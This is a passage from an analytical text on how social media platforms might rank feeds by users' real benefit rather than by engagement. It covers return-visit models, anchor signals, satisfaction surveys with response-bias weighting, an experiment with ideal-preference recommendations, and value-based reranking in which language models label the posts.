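Suppose each clip is worth 1.5 to Ruth while she still wants clips, and her time is worth 1. The platform tries three changes to her feed.

| Ruth's feed | q | p | Average session | Average benefit |
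|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 0.9 | 0 | 10 clips | 5 |
| Clips that interest her for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 clips | 7 |
| More moreish clips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 clips | 1 |
| Even more moreish clips | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 clips | 0 |

The second and third feeds each lengthen her sessions by four clips. (The exact q in the second feed is 13/14.) The second raises her benefit from 5 to 7, while the third cuts it to 1 because she now watches four clips she no longer wants. The platform's data show the same session length for both. If the platform treats longer sessions as a reason to increase moreishness further, engagement keeps rising until Ruth abruptly quits.

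Moreishness can benefit Ruth in this model if moreish clips are also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by half of p. As p increases, her benefit climbs at first and peaks at about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and she watches about 11 clips. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches 19.5 clips, the most she will put up with, and gets no benefit. A platform that banned moreish clips would leave her with a benefit of 5.

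The model therefore shows why session length alone cannot reveal anyone's reflective preferences while p and q are unknown. Extra evidence can separate p from q. Kleinberg and colleagues mention enforced breaks among the design choices that can be interpreted with their model. If a short pause after every clip gave Ruth's deliberate system time to step in, her sessions would fall from 14 clips to 10 on the moreish feed and stay at 14 on the interesting one.

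This reading depends on treating the deliberate system's preferences as the person's real ones, a perspective Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt. Frankfurt's critics questioned the same priority. If the last few clips calm Ruth down after a shift, the second phase has some value for her, and a pause that sends her to bed earlier may not help her. The model also requires that she can predict fairly well what a visit will be worth. Someone who overestimates it every evening would keep opening an app that makes her worse off.

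### Inferring benefit from return visits

In the model, only the deliberate system decides whether to open the app, so that decision carries information that session length does not. Suppose Ruth is tired one evening and her time is worth 1.2 instead of 1. She would still open the app for the interesting feed, which would bring her a benefit of 4.2, but not for the moreish feed, which would bring −1.8. Over many evenings, she would return more often to the feed that does her more good, even though ordinary visits to both last equally long.

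Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) turned a similar idea into a method in *System-2 Recommenders*. Milli and colleagues describe it as judging whether recommendations fit users' deeper preferences by modelling when those users return. It uses a point process, a model of events scattered over time, in which each past interaction raises the chance of another visit. The method splits this effect into a brief rise from clips that gratified an impulse and a much longer one from clips that brought real benefit.

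Suppose a gossip clip on Monday evening makes Ruth much more likely to reopen the app, but the effect halves every three hours. A clip about managing sleep on shift work has a smaller effect that halves every week. By Thursday evening, the gossip clip's effect is almost gone, while about three-quarters of the sleep clip's effect remains. With enough visits from enough users, an analyst can estimate how much lasting effect each kind of content has and rank content by it. Agarwal and colleagues showed that separating short-lived from lasting effects works in principle. They tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the true benefit because they had generated it, so the test doesn't show whether the method finds benefit in real people.

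The method assumes that impulses fade quickly and benefits last, but habits can last too. If Ruth opens the app every night at eleven because she always has, the pull lasts for months, and the method will count it as benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that formal models of addiction include such effects of past consumption on later desires, while their own model leaves them out. Real users apparently do open apps from habit. Morewedge and colleagues cite a lasting drop in Facebook use after people were paid to take a break from it, which is hard to explain if every earlier visit had been a considered choice.

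Return visits can mislead in other ways. People may come back because they got a notification, or because their friends or customers use only that service. Some of the most useful content also gives people no reason to return. If an article answers Ruth's question about sleeping after night shifts, she may open the app less often.

Milli and colleagues predicted that Twitter's ranked timeline would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users return, and happy users should return. Readers did feel a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter did not use anything like the two-speed model, so this result does not refute that model. But it suggests that selecting algorithms for return visits does not protect users from a feed that upsets them.

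### Anchoring the estimate on one trusted action

Another approach is to pick one action whose meaning seems clear, called the anchor, and use it to interpret the others. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) developed this approach and applied it at Twitter, using the option to see a kind of tweet less often as the anchor. The method treats whether a user values a post as a hidden variable that influences everything they do with it, and uses the anchor to estimate how well each other action indicates that value. Milli and colleagues summarise the method as using passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and predicts what users say they want.

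A simplified case shows the logic. Assume that people press "see less often" only on posts they do not value, and that they press it on 1% of those. The platform finds that users pressed it on 0.05% of the posts they liked and on 0.4% of the posts they replied to. Then

share of unvalued posts = press rate among these posts ÷ press rate among all unvalued posts

For liked posts this comes to 0.05/1, or 5%, and for replies to 0.4/1, or 40%. The platform should therefore treat a like as good evidence of value and a reply as poor evidence, and can lower the weight on replies without asking users anything. The 1% figure is an assumption, because the platform cannot see how many unvalued posts people left alone. Whatever the true figure, replied-to posts are eight times as likely as liked ones to be unvalued.

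The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that users press the anchor button only on posts they do not value. The second is that, among those posts, pressing it is unrelated to their other actions. Ruth could break the first by pressing the button on a friend's posts because she saw five in a row, although she values them. The second fails if replying to a post makes people more likely to find the button. Suppose people who reply find it twice as often, and so press it on 2% of the unvalued posts they reply to instead of 1%. The same press rate of 0.4% would then mean that only 20% of the replied-to posts were unvalued, half the platform's estimate.

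Hardly anyone presses such a button out of habit, so habit distorts this method less than it distorts inference from return visits. The bigger problem is that platforms observe the use of these controls far less often than engagement, as Milli and colleagues point out. The people who use them may also differ from those who do not. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues complained that platforms hide their controls deep in the settings. The anchor is a stated preference, so the method depends on people knowing that they can state it. If a user who wants less gossip never finds the button, the model learns how to interpret her clicks from the people who did find it.

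## Asking users whether posts and sessions were worth it

A "see less often" button gives a platform no information about people who never find it. The platform can instead ask randomly chosen users about one post ("Is this post worth your time?") or a whole visit. Only a few people will answer, but the platform needs a ranking score for everyone.

### From a few answers to everyone's feed

The first step is to collect answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) gives unusually exact figures for this step at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the player, and users can tap satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Because questions interrupt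 people, Kuaishou attaches one to only about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those. That is at most one answer per 10,000 views, or about one every 100 days from someone who watches 100 videos a day.

The second step is to train a model that predicts what any user would say about any video. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which Facebook asks people, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer from 1 to 5, and Meta groups the answers into two categories. It then trains a small model on the answers, using the main ranking system's existing predictions as inputs. YouTube trains a similar model on star ratings and holds back some ratings to check its predictions.

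These predictions can be weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. One platform said that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Meta, using a different measure, reports that when its model predicted that a video matched a user's interests, the user agreed 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the rule of thumb the model replaced.

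Even a weak prediction can improve a feed on average, because the system applies it to so many posts. But its prediction for Ruth, the nurse who watches gossip after late shifts, is based mostly on other people's answers. If most late-night gossip viewers say they are satisfied, the model will probably predict that Ruth is satisfied too, even if she regrets the hour every morning.

The third step is to add the predictions to the weighted sum that ranks the feed, alongside those for likes and follows. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok does this. Its survey model mostly predicts complaints, such as "I don't like it" or that a video is sexually suggestive, so these predictions need negative weights to lower a video's rank.

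Kuaishou uses the answers to train its main ranking model instead of adding a separate survey prediction to the live score. Meta adds its prediction to the final score but also uses it earlier, when the system gathers candidates. This earlier use can bring in niche videos that would otherwise never reach the ranking stage.

### What the platforms ask

Facebook was surveying its users well before it asked whether posts were worth their time. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) described a panel of over a thousand people who rated their experience every day. Facebook also asked tens of thousands of other people each day to rate stories from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them.

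*Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) announced that Facebook would use "worth your time" surveys to predict which links people would find worthwhile and rank those links higher. Facebook added photos and videos that August. It also asked people to list their closest friends, then used patterns in the answers, such as friends appearing in the same photos or checking in at the same places, to predict other close friendships. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced tests of further questions, including whether a post was inspirational and whether people wanted more or less of topics such as cooking and politics. Meta still lists the "worth your time" surveys among the sources of its predictions.

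YouTube turned to surveys after finding clicks and watch time inadequate. Recommending videos by clicks favored those with misleading titles, so in 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also spend time on videos they later regret watching, so YouTube began measuring "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that the viewer rates four or five stars. If Ruth watches 40 minutes of gossip that she rates three stars and a ten-minute video about sleep that she rates five, her watch time is 50 minutes and her valued watchtime is ten.

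YouTube has since confirmed that it still uses surveys but has said little about how much they count. On its help page, it names long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal and lists survey responses among the signals. Search Engine Journal quotes Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, saying that the company wants to know how viewers feel about the time they spend. In a September 2026 interview on YouTube's own channel, he said that no signal has a fixed weight, because its importance varies between people, between devices and over time for the same person. PPC Land points out that the interview came with no supporting data.

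Pinterest's practice is less clear. Two of Cunningham's co-authors worked there, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual posts, but the paper does not name the five.

Different survey questions measure different things. Gossip matches Ruth's interests very well, so she could honestly give it a 5 in the Reels survey while wishing she watched less of it. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed significantly between asking whether people like a post and asking whether it is "good for the world". They also found it hard to get answers below four on five-point scales. A post can easily count as "worth your time", and the answers barely separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube has tried to spread out the answers with a scale that runs from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

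Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can also experiment with survey questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, users' answers partly served to support a decision the company already favoured.

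Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. Someone may be delighted with a video claiming the Earth is flat, but YouTube says it does not want to recommend such videos. It relies on trained human evaluators to judge accuracy. A critic quoted in Fortune (2019) makes the same point about extremist videos, which their audiences tend to like.

### When they ask

Companies also differ in how long they wait before asking.

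| When the platform asks | What it asks | Where |
|---|---|---|
| While the video plays | Are you satisfied with this video? | Kuaishou |
| Just after viewing | Does this video match your interests? | Facebook Reels |
| Mostly outside the immediate reaction | Is this post worth your time? | Facebook |
| At the start of the next visit | How was your last visit? | Several platforms at the workshop |
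| The same day | Which problems, such as clickbait, did you meet on your homepage today? | YouTube |
| Up to a week later | Have you met bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days? | Facebook and Instagram |

Li and colleagues want users' immediate reactions because they regard the experience during a video as the most direct evidence of satisfaction. Gupta argues that answers given at other times complete the picture of what people value. The better timing depends on what the platform wants to know. Seven seconds into a clip, a user can say whether it is fun, but not yet whether an hour-long session was worth it.

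Asking about a session at the user's next visit gives them time to judge all of it, but people who disliked the session enough to stay away never see the question, so the results leave out their opinions. A platform could email them, though probably few would reply.

None of these companies describes asking users about a particular post weeks later. By then Ruth would have forgotten most of the clips, and her answer would largely reflect her opinion of the app. A long delay is better suited to asking whether anything she watched last month proved useful, since the advice about sleep might take weeks to help. To learn how much delay changes the answers, a platform could ask some randomly chosen viewers about a video immediately and others the next morning. No platform appears to have published such a comparison.

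### Who answers

A platform can choose at random whom to ask, but the people who reply may differ from those who don't, which is called response bias. Suppose a platform surveys 500 heavy users, 80% of whom are satisfied, and 500 light users, 20% of whom are satisfied. One in ten heavy users answers, but only one in fifty light users does. If satisfaction doesn't affect who answers within each group, about 70% of the replies will come from satisfied users, even though only 50% of the people surveyed are satisfied.

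| | Heavy users | Light users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied people | 400 | 100 | 500 (50%) |
| Answers received | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Satisfied answers | 40 | 2 | 42 (70%) |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 | |
| Satisfied answers after weighting | 400 | 100 | 500 out of 1,000 (50%) |

The raw answers suggest that 70% of users are satisfied, when the true figure is 50%. A model trained on them would mostly learn what pleases heavy users. The remedy is to weight each answer by the inverse of the response rate. A heavy user's answer counts 1/0.10 = 10 times and a light user's counts 1/0.02 = 50 times, so that each stands for the right number of people. Then

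corrected rate = total weight of satisfied answers ÷ total weight of all answers = 500/1,000 = 50%

TikTok's version works the same way, except that users do not fall into two groups. Yu and colleagues train a second model to estimate how likely each person is to answer, partly from how often they have submitted surveys before, and use the inverse of that estimate as the weight. In the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely, weighting improved predictions for the satisfaction survey. The chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen "I don't like it" answer above a randomly chosen other answer rose from 71% to 85.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The test could use only completed surveys, so it is unknown whether predictions also improved for people who never answer.

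Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few people, a problem that more answers would fix. In the example, ten light users represent 500. If one more of the ten had been satisfied, the corrected rate would have risen from 50% to 55%, while one more satisfied answer among the heavy users would have raised it by only one point.

More answers would not help if the decision to reply depends on something the platform hasn't recorded. Suppose light users who dislike what they see tend to close the app before they reach the question, so 6% of the 100 satisfied light users answer but only 1% of the 400 dissatisfied ones do. The platform receives six satisfied answers and four dissatisfied ones. The response rate among the 500 light users is still 2%, so the platform still gives each answer a weight of 50. The six satisfied answers now count as 300 people, which brings the corrected total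 to 400 + 300 = 700 out of 1,000. The platform reports 70% satisfaction, although the true rate is still 50%, and it can't detect the error from its records.

Inverse weighting therefore works only if, among users the platform treats as alike, whether someone responds doesn't depend on what they would say. Recording more about users makes this more plausible but cannot guarantee it. A better check would be to pay a random sample enough that nearly everyone responds, then compare their answers with the weighted estimate.

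Even if everyone replies, some answers may be bad. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people tap at random. Others answer strategically, and Fortune reports that viewers have coordinated negative survey responses to try to sabotage videos. Sending surveys at random offers some protection against this, because a group can press dislike whenever it wants but can answer only the surveys its members happen to receive.

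### What happened when platforms used the answers

Companies have tested survey-based ranking on very large numbers of users. In Meta's experiment on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Kuaishou saw smaller changes in a seven-day test in two parts of its service, where satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in each. TikTok reports that its launch reduced dislikes by 2.57%, reports by 1.75% and the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

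These results suggest that the feeds changed as their designers intended. They are weaker evidence that users were better off, because each company judged its new feed partly by the same survey it had used to build that feed. If Ruth's answers reflect only her interest in gossip, a feed trained on them can raise her ratings by showing her more interesting gossip.

The rise in engagement is surprising if surveys are meant to correct for engagement. People may come back to things they value, or the surveys may already measure something close to engagement. Kuaishou checked its question by showing that people who answered "satisfied" engaged more than usual with the video and people who answered "dissatisfied" engaged less. This shows that the answers aren't noise. But the most useful answers for correcting a feed would come from people who watched to the end and wished they hadn't, and under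 this check, those answers would count against the survey. Companies also have little reason to launch a survey model that lowers engagement, or to write about one.

In an internal Facebook test from 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days, according to a document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The effect of such predictions on long-term use is less certain. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention but that other models were not, and the paper found no clear public evidence on the question. Meta has since reported better retention without publishing a figure, and Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04%.

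Ratings of a whole platform are much harder to shift than ratings of posts. Most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little to detect reliably, and they typically change well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Experiments on individual users also miss effects that spread between people, so these results do not show that feeds have no effect on well-being. One platform advised keeping the goal narrow. For example, a platform can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but making teenagers happier in general is quite difficult.

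### Recommending what people would ideally read

The questions so far are about how people found the posts they saw. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked people what they would like to want, and tested whether recommendations based on their answers served them better.

The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each one, participants answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers set aside ten articles for which the actual and ideal answers tended to differ. They then trained models to predict both preferences for those ten from people's "read now"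 and "save for later" answers about the other 42.

The main experiment had 6,488 new participants, who rated the 42 articles but did not answer the "actual" or "ideal" questions. The models predicted both preferences for them, just as a platform's model predicts survey answers for people it has not asked. Each participant then received one recommendation, randomly assigned to be the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one of the ten. They rated the recommendation, said whether they would choose to read the article, and then had to read it regardless of their answer.

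The two models picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom their picks differed. Khambatta and colleagues preregistered eleven predictions, and ten were correct.

| Measure (1 to 7 unless stated) | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
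| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked on and enjoyed recommendations based on their ideal preferences less than those based on their actual preferences, but felt better off with them. A typical ideal-preference article gave personal finance tips, while a typical actual-preference article covered a paternity scandal. The results did not support the prediction that actual-preference articles would make people more inclined to read similar ones in future.

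The comparison somewhat favoured the ideal recommendations. When the researchers simulated recommendations for the training group, the ideal picks scored about 15 points higher than the actual picks on ideal preference, but the actual picks scored only about 4 points higher on actual preference. A platform with years of click data could probably find more tempting articles than this model did, and choosing the ideal feed might then reduce enjoyment and clicks by more.

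A quick rating is also still a stated preference, even when the question asks what people would "ideally" want. People may answer to look good, or name tastes they admire but don't want to act on. Ruth might say she ideally wants to read about pensions in the same way she wishes she liked Russian novels.

Participants also had to read the recommended article, although 60% of those who received an ideal recommendation would not have chosen to. The benefits did not depend significantly on whether they would have chosen to read it, but on a real feed, people who skipped the article would get nothing from it. Participants reported feeling better off moments after reading, before any finance tips could have saved them money. The amounts they said they would pay were hypothetical, and almost half of the participants in a pilot study had said zero.

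The experiment lasted one session and tested a single recommendation per person, so it cannot show whether people would tire of a feed they enjoy less, or come to like articles they at first only wished they wanted to read. Both are plausible over a few months. Participants were slightly more willing to use the ideal service again, but they were only predicting their own behaviour.

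## Asking users for their values and scoring posts by them

The surveys described so far ask about particular posts, sessions or articles, so a platform has to keep asking. A person's values apply to many posts. If Ruth says that caring for others matters a great deal to her and power matters little, software can apply that answer to every post that reaches her feed, including those on subjects she was never asked about.

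In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a feed for X that ranks posts by each user's values. Users set a weight for each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, a language model judges how strongly each post expresses each value, and a formula combines these weights and judgments.

### From weights to a ranking

Each weight runs from −1 to 1. A positive weight asks for more posts expressing the value, a negative one asks for fewer, and zero leaves the value out. The value labels come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which reads a post's text, images and link descriptions alongside definitions of all 19 values and two posts that the researchers scored by hand. For each value it returns a whole number from 0 (the post does not support the value) to 6 (the post strongly reflects it). Then

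value score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each w is the user's weight and each v is the post's label. The software sorts posts by this score and keeps X's original order wherever two posts tie. The formula is the same kind of weighted sum that ranks an ordinary feed, except that the user sets the weights and the other numbers describe the post instead of predicting what the user will do.

Suppose the user in the earlier two-post example puts 0.6 on caring for others, 0.4 on independence, and zero on every other value. The labels below are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which does not affect the order of the posts.

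| | Caring | Independence | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (hostile political post) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Post B (careful explainer) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.70 |

Post B now scores much higher than post A, although post A had much higher predicted engagement. A platform would probably combine the two scores. The prototype uses engagement only to break ties, because X had already selected the posts for engagement.

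A negative weight lowers the score of posts that express a value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues imagine two users, Jeanne and Jeff. Jeanne gives a weight of 1 to caring and similar values and −1 to the values opposite them in Schwartz's circle, such as achievement and power, while Jeff does the reverse. A post labeled 6 for caring scores 6 for Jeanne and −6 for Jeff. Jeanne could still give achievement a positive weight if she wanted to hear about her colleagues' successes.

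The formula does not treat caring and power as conflicting, so a user can set both to 1, and posts that express both will rise to the top. People who could set all 19 weights still tended to give neighbouring values similar weights and opposed values different ones, but the tendency was weak (a correlation of −0.15 between two values' distance on the circle and the product of their weights).

The labels don't distinguish posts that are unrelated to a value from posts that oppose it. A post that sneers at people who care gets a 0 for caring, the same as a post that has nothing to do with caring. A high weight on caring therefore raises posts that support it but cannot lower posts that attack it. To lower those posts, the user has to find another value they express, perhaps power, and give it a negative weight.

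### Could people tell the feeds apart?

The first experiment ranked feeds by one value at a time. In March 2025, 141 American X users answered a 57-item questionnaire that measures how important each of the 19 values is to a person. A browser extension collected posts from their own "For You" feeds. For each of a participant's four highest-ranked values, the software took roughly 270 new posts and showed two unlabelled lists side by side. One list had the top twenty posts for that value, and the other had the top twenty in X's order. Participants chose the list they thought contained more content reflecting the value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about half the trials.

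People recognised some values in their feeds much more often than others. They recognised feeds ranked for caring 89.7% of the time, for independent thought 72.6% of the time, and for interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting others) 47.1% of the time, though only 17 people had the conformity trial. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that caring is easier to grasp, and that X's feed may already favour posts about independence and novelty, so ranking for those values changes it less.

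The second experiment, in July 2025, let 250 people choose their own weights with sliders. Everyone saw all 19 sliders but could move at most one, two, three, four, five or all 19 of them, depending on their group. They watched their feed change as they moved the sliders. Then, in four rounds with new posts each time, they tried to tell which of two feeds was ranked by their settings and which by X.

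Participants correctly picked their own feed in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% for people who had moved one slider and 61.5% for those who had moved several, but among the latter the number of sliders made little difference. By the same calculation as before, people recognised their own feed in only about a quarter of trials and guessed in the rest. X's feed may be hard to distinguish because it already reflects users' values a little. When another group compared their feed with randomly shuffled posts instead, those with all 19 sliders succeeded in 69.4% of trials, compared with 61.0% against X's feed.

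For the 47 people who could move every slider, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared 188 value-ranked feeds with X's order. The mean Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, was 0.06, so the two orders were almost unrelated and only about 53% of pairs of posts kept their order. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. A tau near zero cannot show this, because a formula that ignores engagement would produce one even if its labels were noise. The recognition tests are better evidence that the feeds changed in the direction people had asked for.

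The researchers measured the strength of each value in a feed by adding up its labels, giving more weight to posts near the top. Pleasure and novelty were strongest in X's feeds. The audit that found X amplifying tradition and security measured what the ranking adds to posts from followed accounts, not which values are most common. With users' own settings, values concerned with the welfare of others gained an average of 4.47 points out of a possible 42.4, and self-enhancement values gained 1.27.

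Participants used these feeds for a single session, and neither experiment tested whether anyone was better off for reading them.

### Valuing something and wanting to see it

The questionnaire and the sliders elicit rather different answers about a person's values. Among the 47 people who had every slider, the correlation between a person's questionnaire scores and slider settings averaged 0.39 and was positive for 93.6% of them. People therefore tend to turn up what they value, but other considerations clearly affect their settings too.

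Jahanbakhsh and colleagues watched 13 other people use the sliders while thinking aloud. Several started with a topic and then looked for a value to match it. One raised achievement, hoping to get more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned it down because they expected X users to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Ruth could likewise rank caring near the top in a questionnaire but turn it down on her phone after a whole shift of looking after people.

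The questionnaire comes closer to measuring values, while the sliders record a stated preference about content. The sliders are probably the better guide for steering a feed right now. But a low setting for nature on X would be weak evidence that this person doesn't care about nature, and a poor basis for ranking their feed on another service. The researchers recommend letting people revisit their settings, though it is unknown how much those settings would change over a month.

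### A library of 78 values

Schwartz's list is broad but has no entry for humour or accuracy. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces a longer list and a browser extension that uses it to reorder people's X feeds as they browse.

They started with 145 values from six existing lists. Three lists came from psychology and the study of cultures: Milton Rokeach's value survey, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The other three covered recommender systems, Reddit communities and the Chinese social network Weibo. Two researchers kept only the values that a reader could identify in a single post without relying heavily on personal taste, which left 111. They then had a language model label posts from 100 users' feeds and merged values that tended to appear in the same posts (a correlation of at least 0.6), which left 78.

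Both steps have drawbacks. "Diversity of content" was removed because no single post can be diverse, so a user who values variety has no direct way to ask for it. Merging by correlation combines values that X users express together, even if people would distinguish them. The term "value" is also used loosely in the library, where one entry is "Spam, Reposts, Bots", which 43.2% of people with the full list chose to see less of.

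Alexandria uses the same kind of weighted sum, with simpler labels of 0 (absent), 1 (weakly present) and 2 (strongly present). It gathers about 70 posts at a time and takes five to ten seconds to label and sort them. To check the labels, Kolluri and colleagues tested 12 of the 78 values on 30 posts each. In 81.2% of cases, the model's labels matched the average of five human raters on whether a value was present.

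In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a single list. In a later experiment with 257 people, 44 got the full library and the rest each got one of the six lists. They all had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. Of those who could choose the library's least popular value, 31.8% did. People with a single list gave 84 responses naming values they had looked for and not found. The library had a counterpart for 55 of these (65.5%), but not for others such as wealth and queerness.

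The choice of list also changed people's answers. The average weight on equality was 0.50 for people given a short list that included it and 0.07 for people given the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the longer list let people be more precise, for instance by choosing compassion or broad-mindedness instead. That is plausible, but people may also have overlooked equality among the 78 entries or divided their attention among more values. Either way, a designer would have been wrong to treat the short-list answers as a measure of how much people care about equality. The same caution applies to the five values that Alexandria shows new users first.

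As a supplementary check, the researchers gave three language models 1,510 pairs of feeds along with the users' weights. The models identified the value-ranked feed 71.3% of the time. This shows that the reordering was detectable, but the labeller was also a language model. The study did not follow anyone long enough to learn whether they would keep using Alexandria or return to X's ranking.

### Readers disagree about what a post expresses

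Both systems assume that a post has a correct label for each value. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 1,079 Americans, who each rated 30 posts from a pool of 5,211. The raters disagreed a great deal, even though they had completed training and passed a short test on what the values mean. For example, everyone who rated a post pointing out that not every disability is visible thought it strongly expressed concern for everyone's welfare and did not express tradition. But some saw a reminder to be humble about judging others, while others saw little or no humility in it.

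The researchers compared whole sets of labels for the same post by rank correlation.

| One reader's labels compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on readers' average labels | 0.294 |
| The same model adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

These numbers look very low, but Epstein and colleagues warn that they understate agreement. Most labels are zero, so if two readers each see one faint value in a post and pick different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree on the other 17 values. The measure also leaves out posts in which a reader saw no values, even if every reader agreed that there were none. Comparisons between rows are more informative than the absolute figures.

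The untrained model agreed with readers less than they agreed with one another. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found, on posts from the same dataset, that GPT-4o's labels were closer to the average reader's than a typical individual's were (an average error of 0.95 against 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 6). The two results are compatible, because labels can be close to the average and still rank the values badly for a particular person. Newer models may predict the average reader better, but no single label can match the judgments of two readers who disagree.

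To personalise the labels, Epstein and colleagues asked each person 25 calibration questions, such as how far a given post reflects caring. They chose the questions that had most divided an earlier group of raters. For each value, a statistical model combined the person's answers with labels from the trained GPT-4o to predict how far that person would think a new post reflects the value.

The paper reports a 66% improvement for the personalised labels over another reader's labels. Most of that comes from training GPT-4o on human ratings. Personalisation itself raised the correlation by about 14%, from 0.294 to 0.334. This gain may be smaller for new users, because the test used new posts but the same people whose ratings had helped train the model.

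Disagreement on this scale would not reorder posts A and B. The average reader's label for caring differed from everyone else's average by about 1.6 points out of 6, the largest gap for any value, and for independent thought by 1.1. If a user saw that much less of both values in post B and that much more of both in post A, B's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.46 and A's would rise from 0.10 to 0.34. But many of the 200 or so posts competing for twenty places will have scores much closer together than A's and B's, and their order could easily depend on whose reading of them the model has learned.

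Whether people see a value in a post also depends on their own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including independent thought, how strongly raters held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. A user who asks for more independent thought may therefore see it in posts where the model detects none, and conclude that the request had no effect.

### A post can express a value without serving it

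One of the two hand-scored posts in the prompt used by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reports that a child carrying a white flag has been killed, and it is scored 6 for caring, the maximum. The post does express care for victims of war, and a user who raises the weight on caring may want to see it. But another user might raise it to read about people being kind to each other, and instead get a feed full of posts about civilians being killed.

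A hostile post can also get a high value score. Suppose post A attacks its political opponents for abandoning the sick, and the model raises its label for caring to 0.8. Its value score rises from 0.10 to 0.52, though the post is just as hostile. Achievement is similarly ambiguous, since reading about other people's promotions may not further a reader's own ambitions. Kolluri and colleagues describe an imaginary user, Tina, who finds such posts overwhelming.

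Users can correct some of this themselves. Tina turns achievement down and humour up, and her feed improves. The participant who turned down nature on X did much the same. This works as long as people notice the problem and guess the right slider, but several think-aloud participants could not predict what a slider would do. These corrections also move the weights further from the person's values, so the system ends up recording how a topic appears on X.

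A more direct remedy would be to let people describe what they want in their own words. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of someone who wants caring and societal security only in political posts, which sliders cannot express. Designers could also label posts by whether reading them would help this person care for others, instead of whether they reflect caring. That is much closer to what Ruth wants, but judging it requires knowing a lot about her, and readers would probably disagree about it even more. Until someone tests whether people live more by their values after using such a feed, a high value score shows only what a post is about and which side it takes.

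### Hearing only one's own values

Kolluri and colleagues note that a feed that promotes each user's values could end up sorting people by party, because American conservatives tend towards the values Schwartz groups as conservation and liberals towards universalism. They call this a values-based filter bubble. The simulated Twitter feed described earlier gives the worry some support, since it showed people fewer posts by their political opponents when it ranked by stated preference.

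A value is less tied to party than a yes or no to a particular tweet, though, and people on opposite political sides can express the same one. One participant in the study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues liked the sliders for this reason and hoped to see more than the worst of the other side. Another raised the achievement slider and found posts by a motivational speaker alongside the AI content. These are only two people's impressions, and neither the slider experiments nor the Alexandria experiment was designed to measure whether feeds became more one-sided. That would have required counting posts from each political side before and after reranking.

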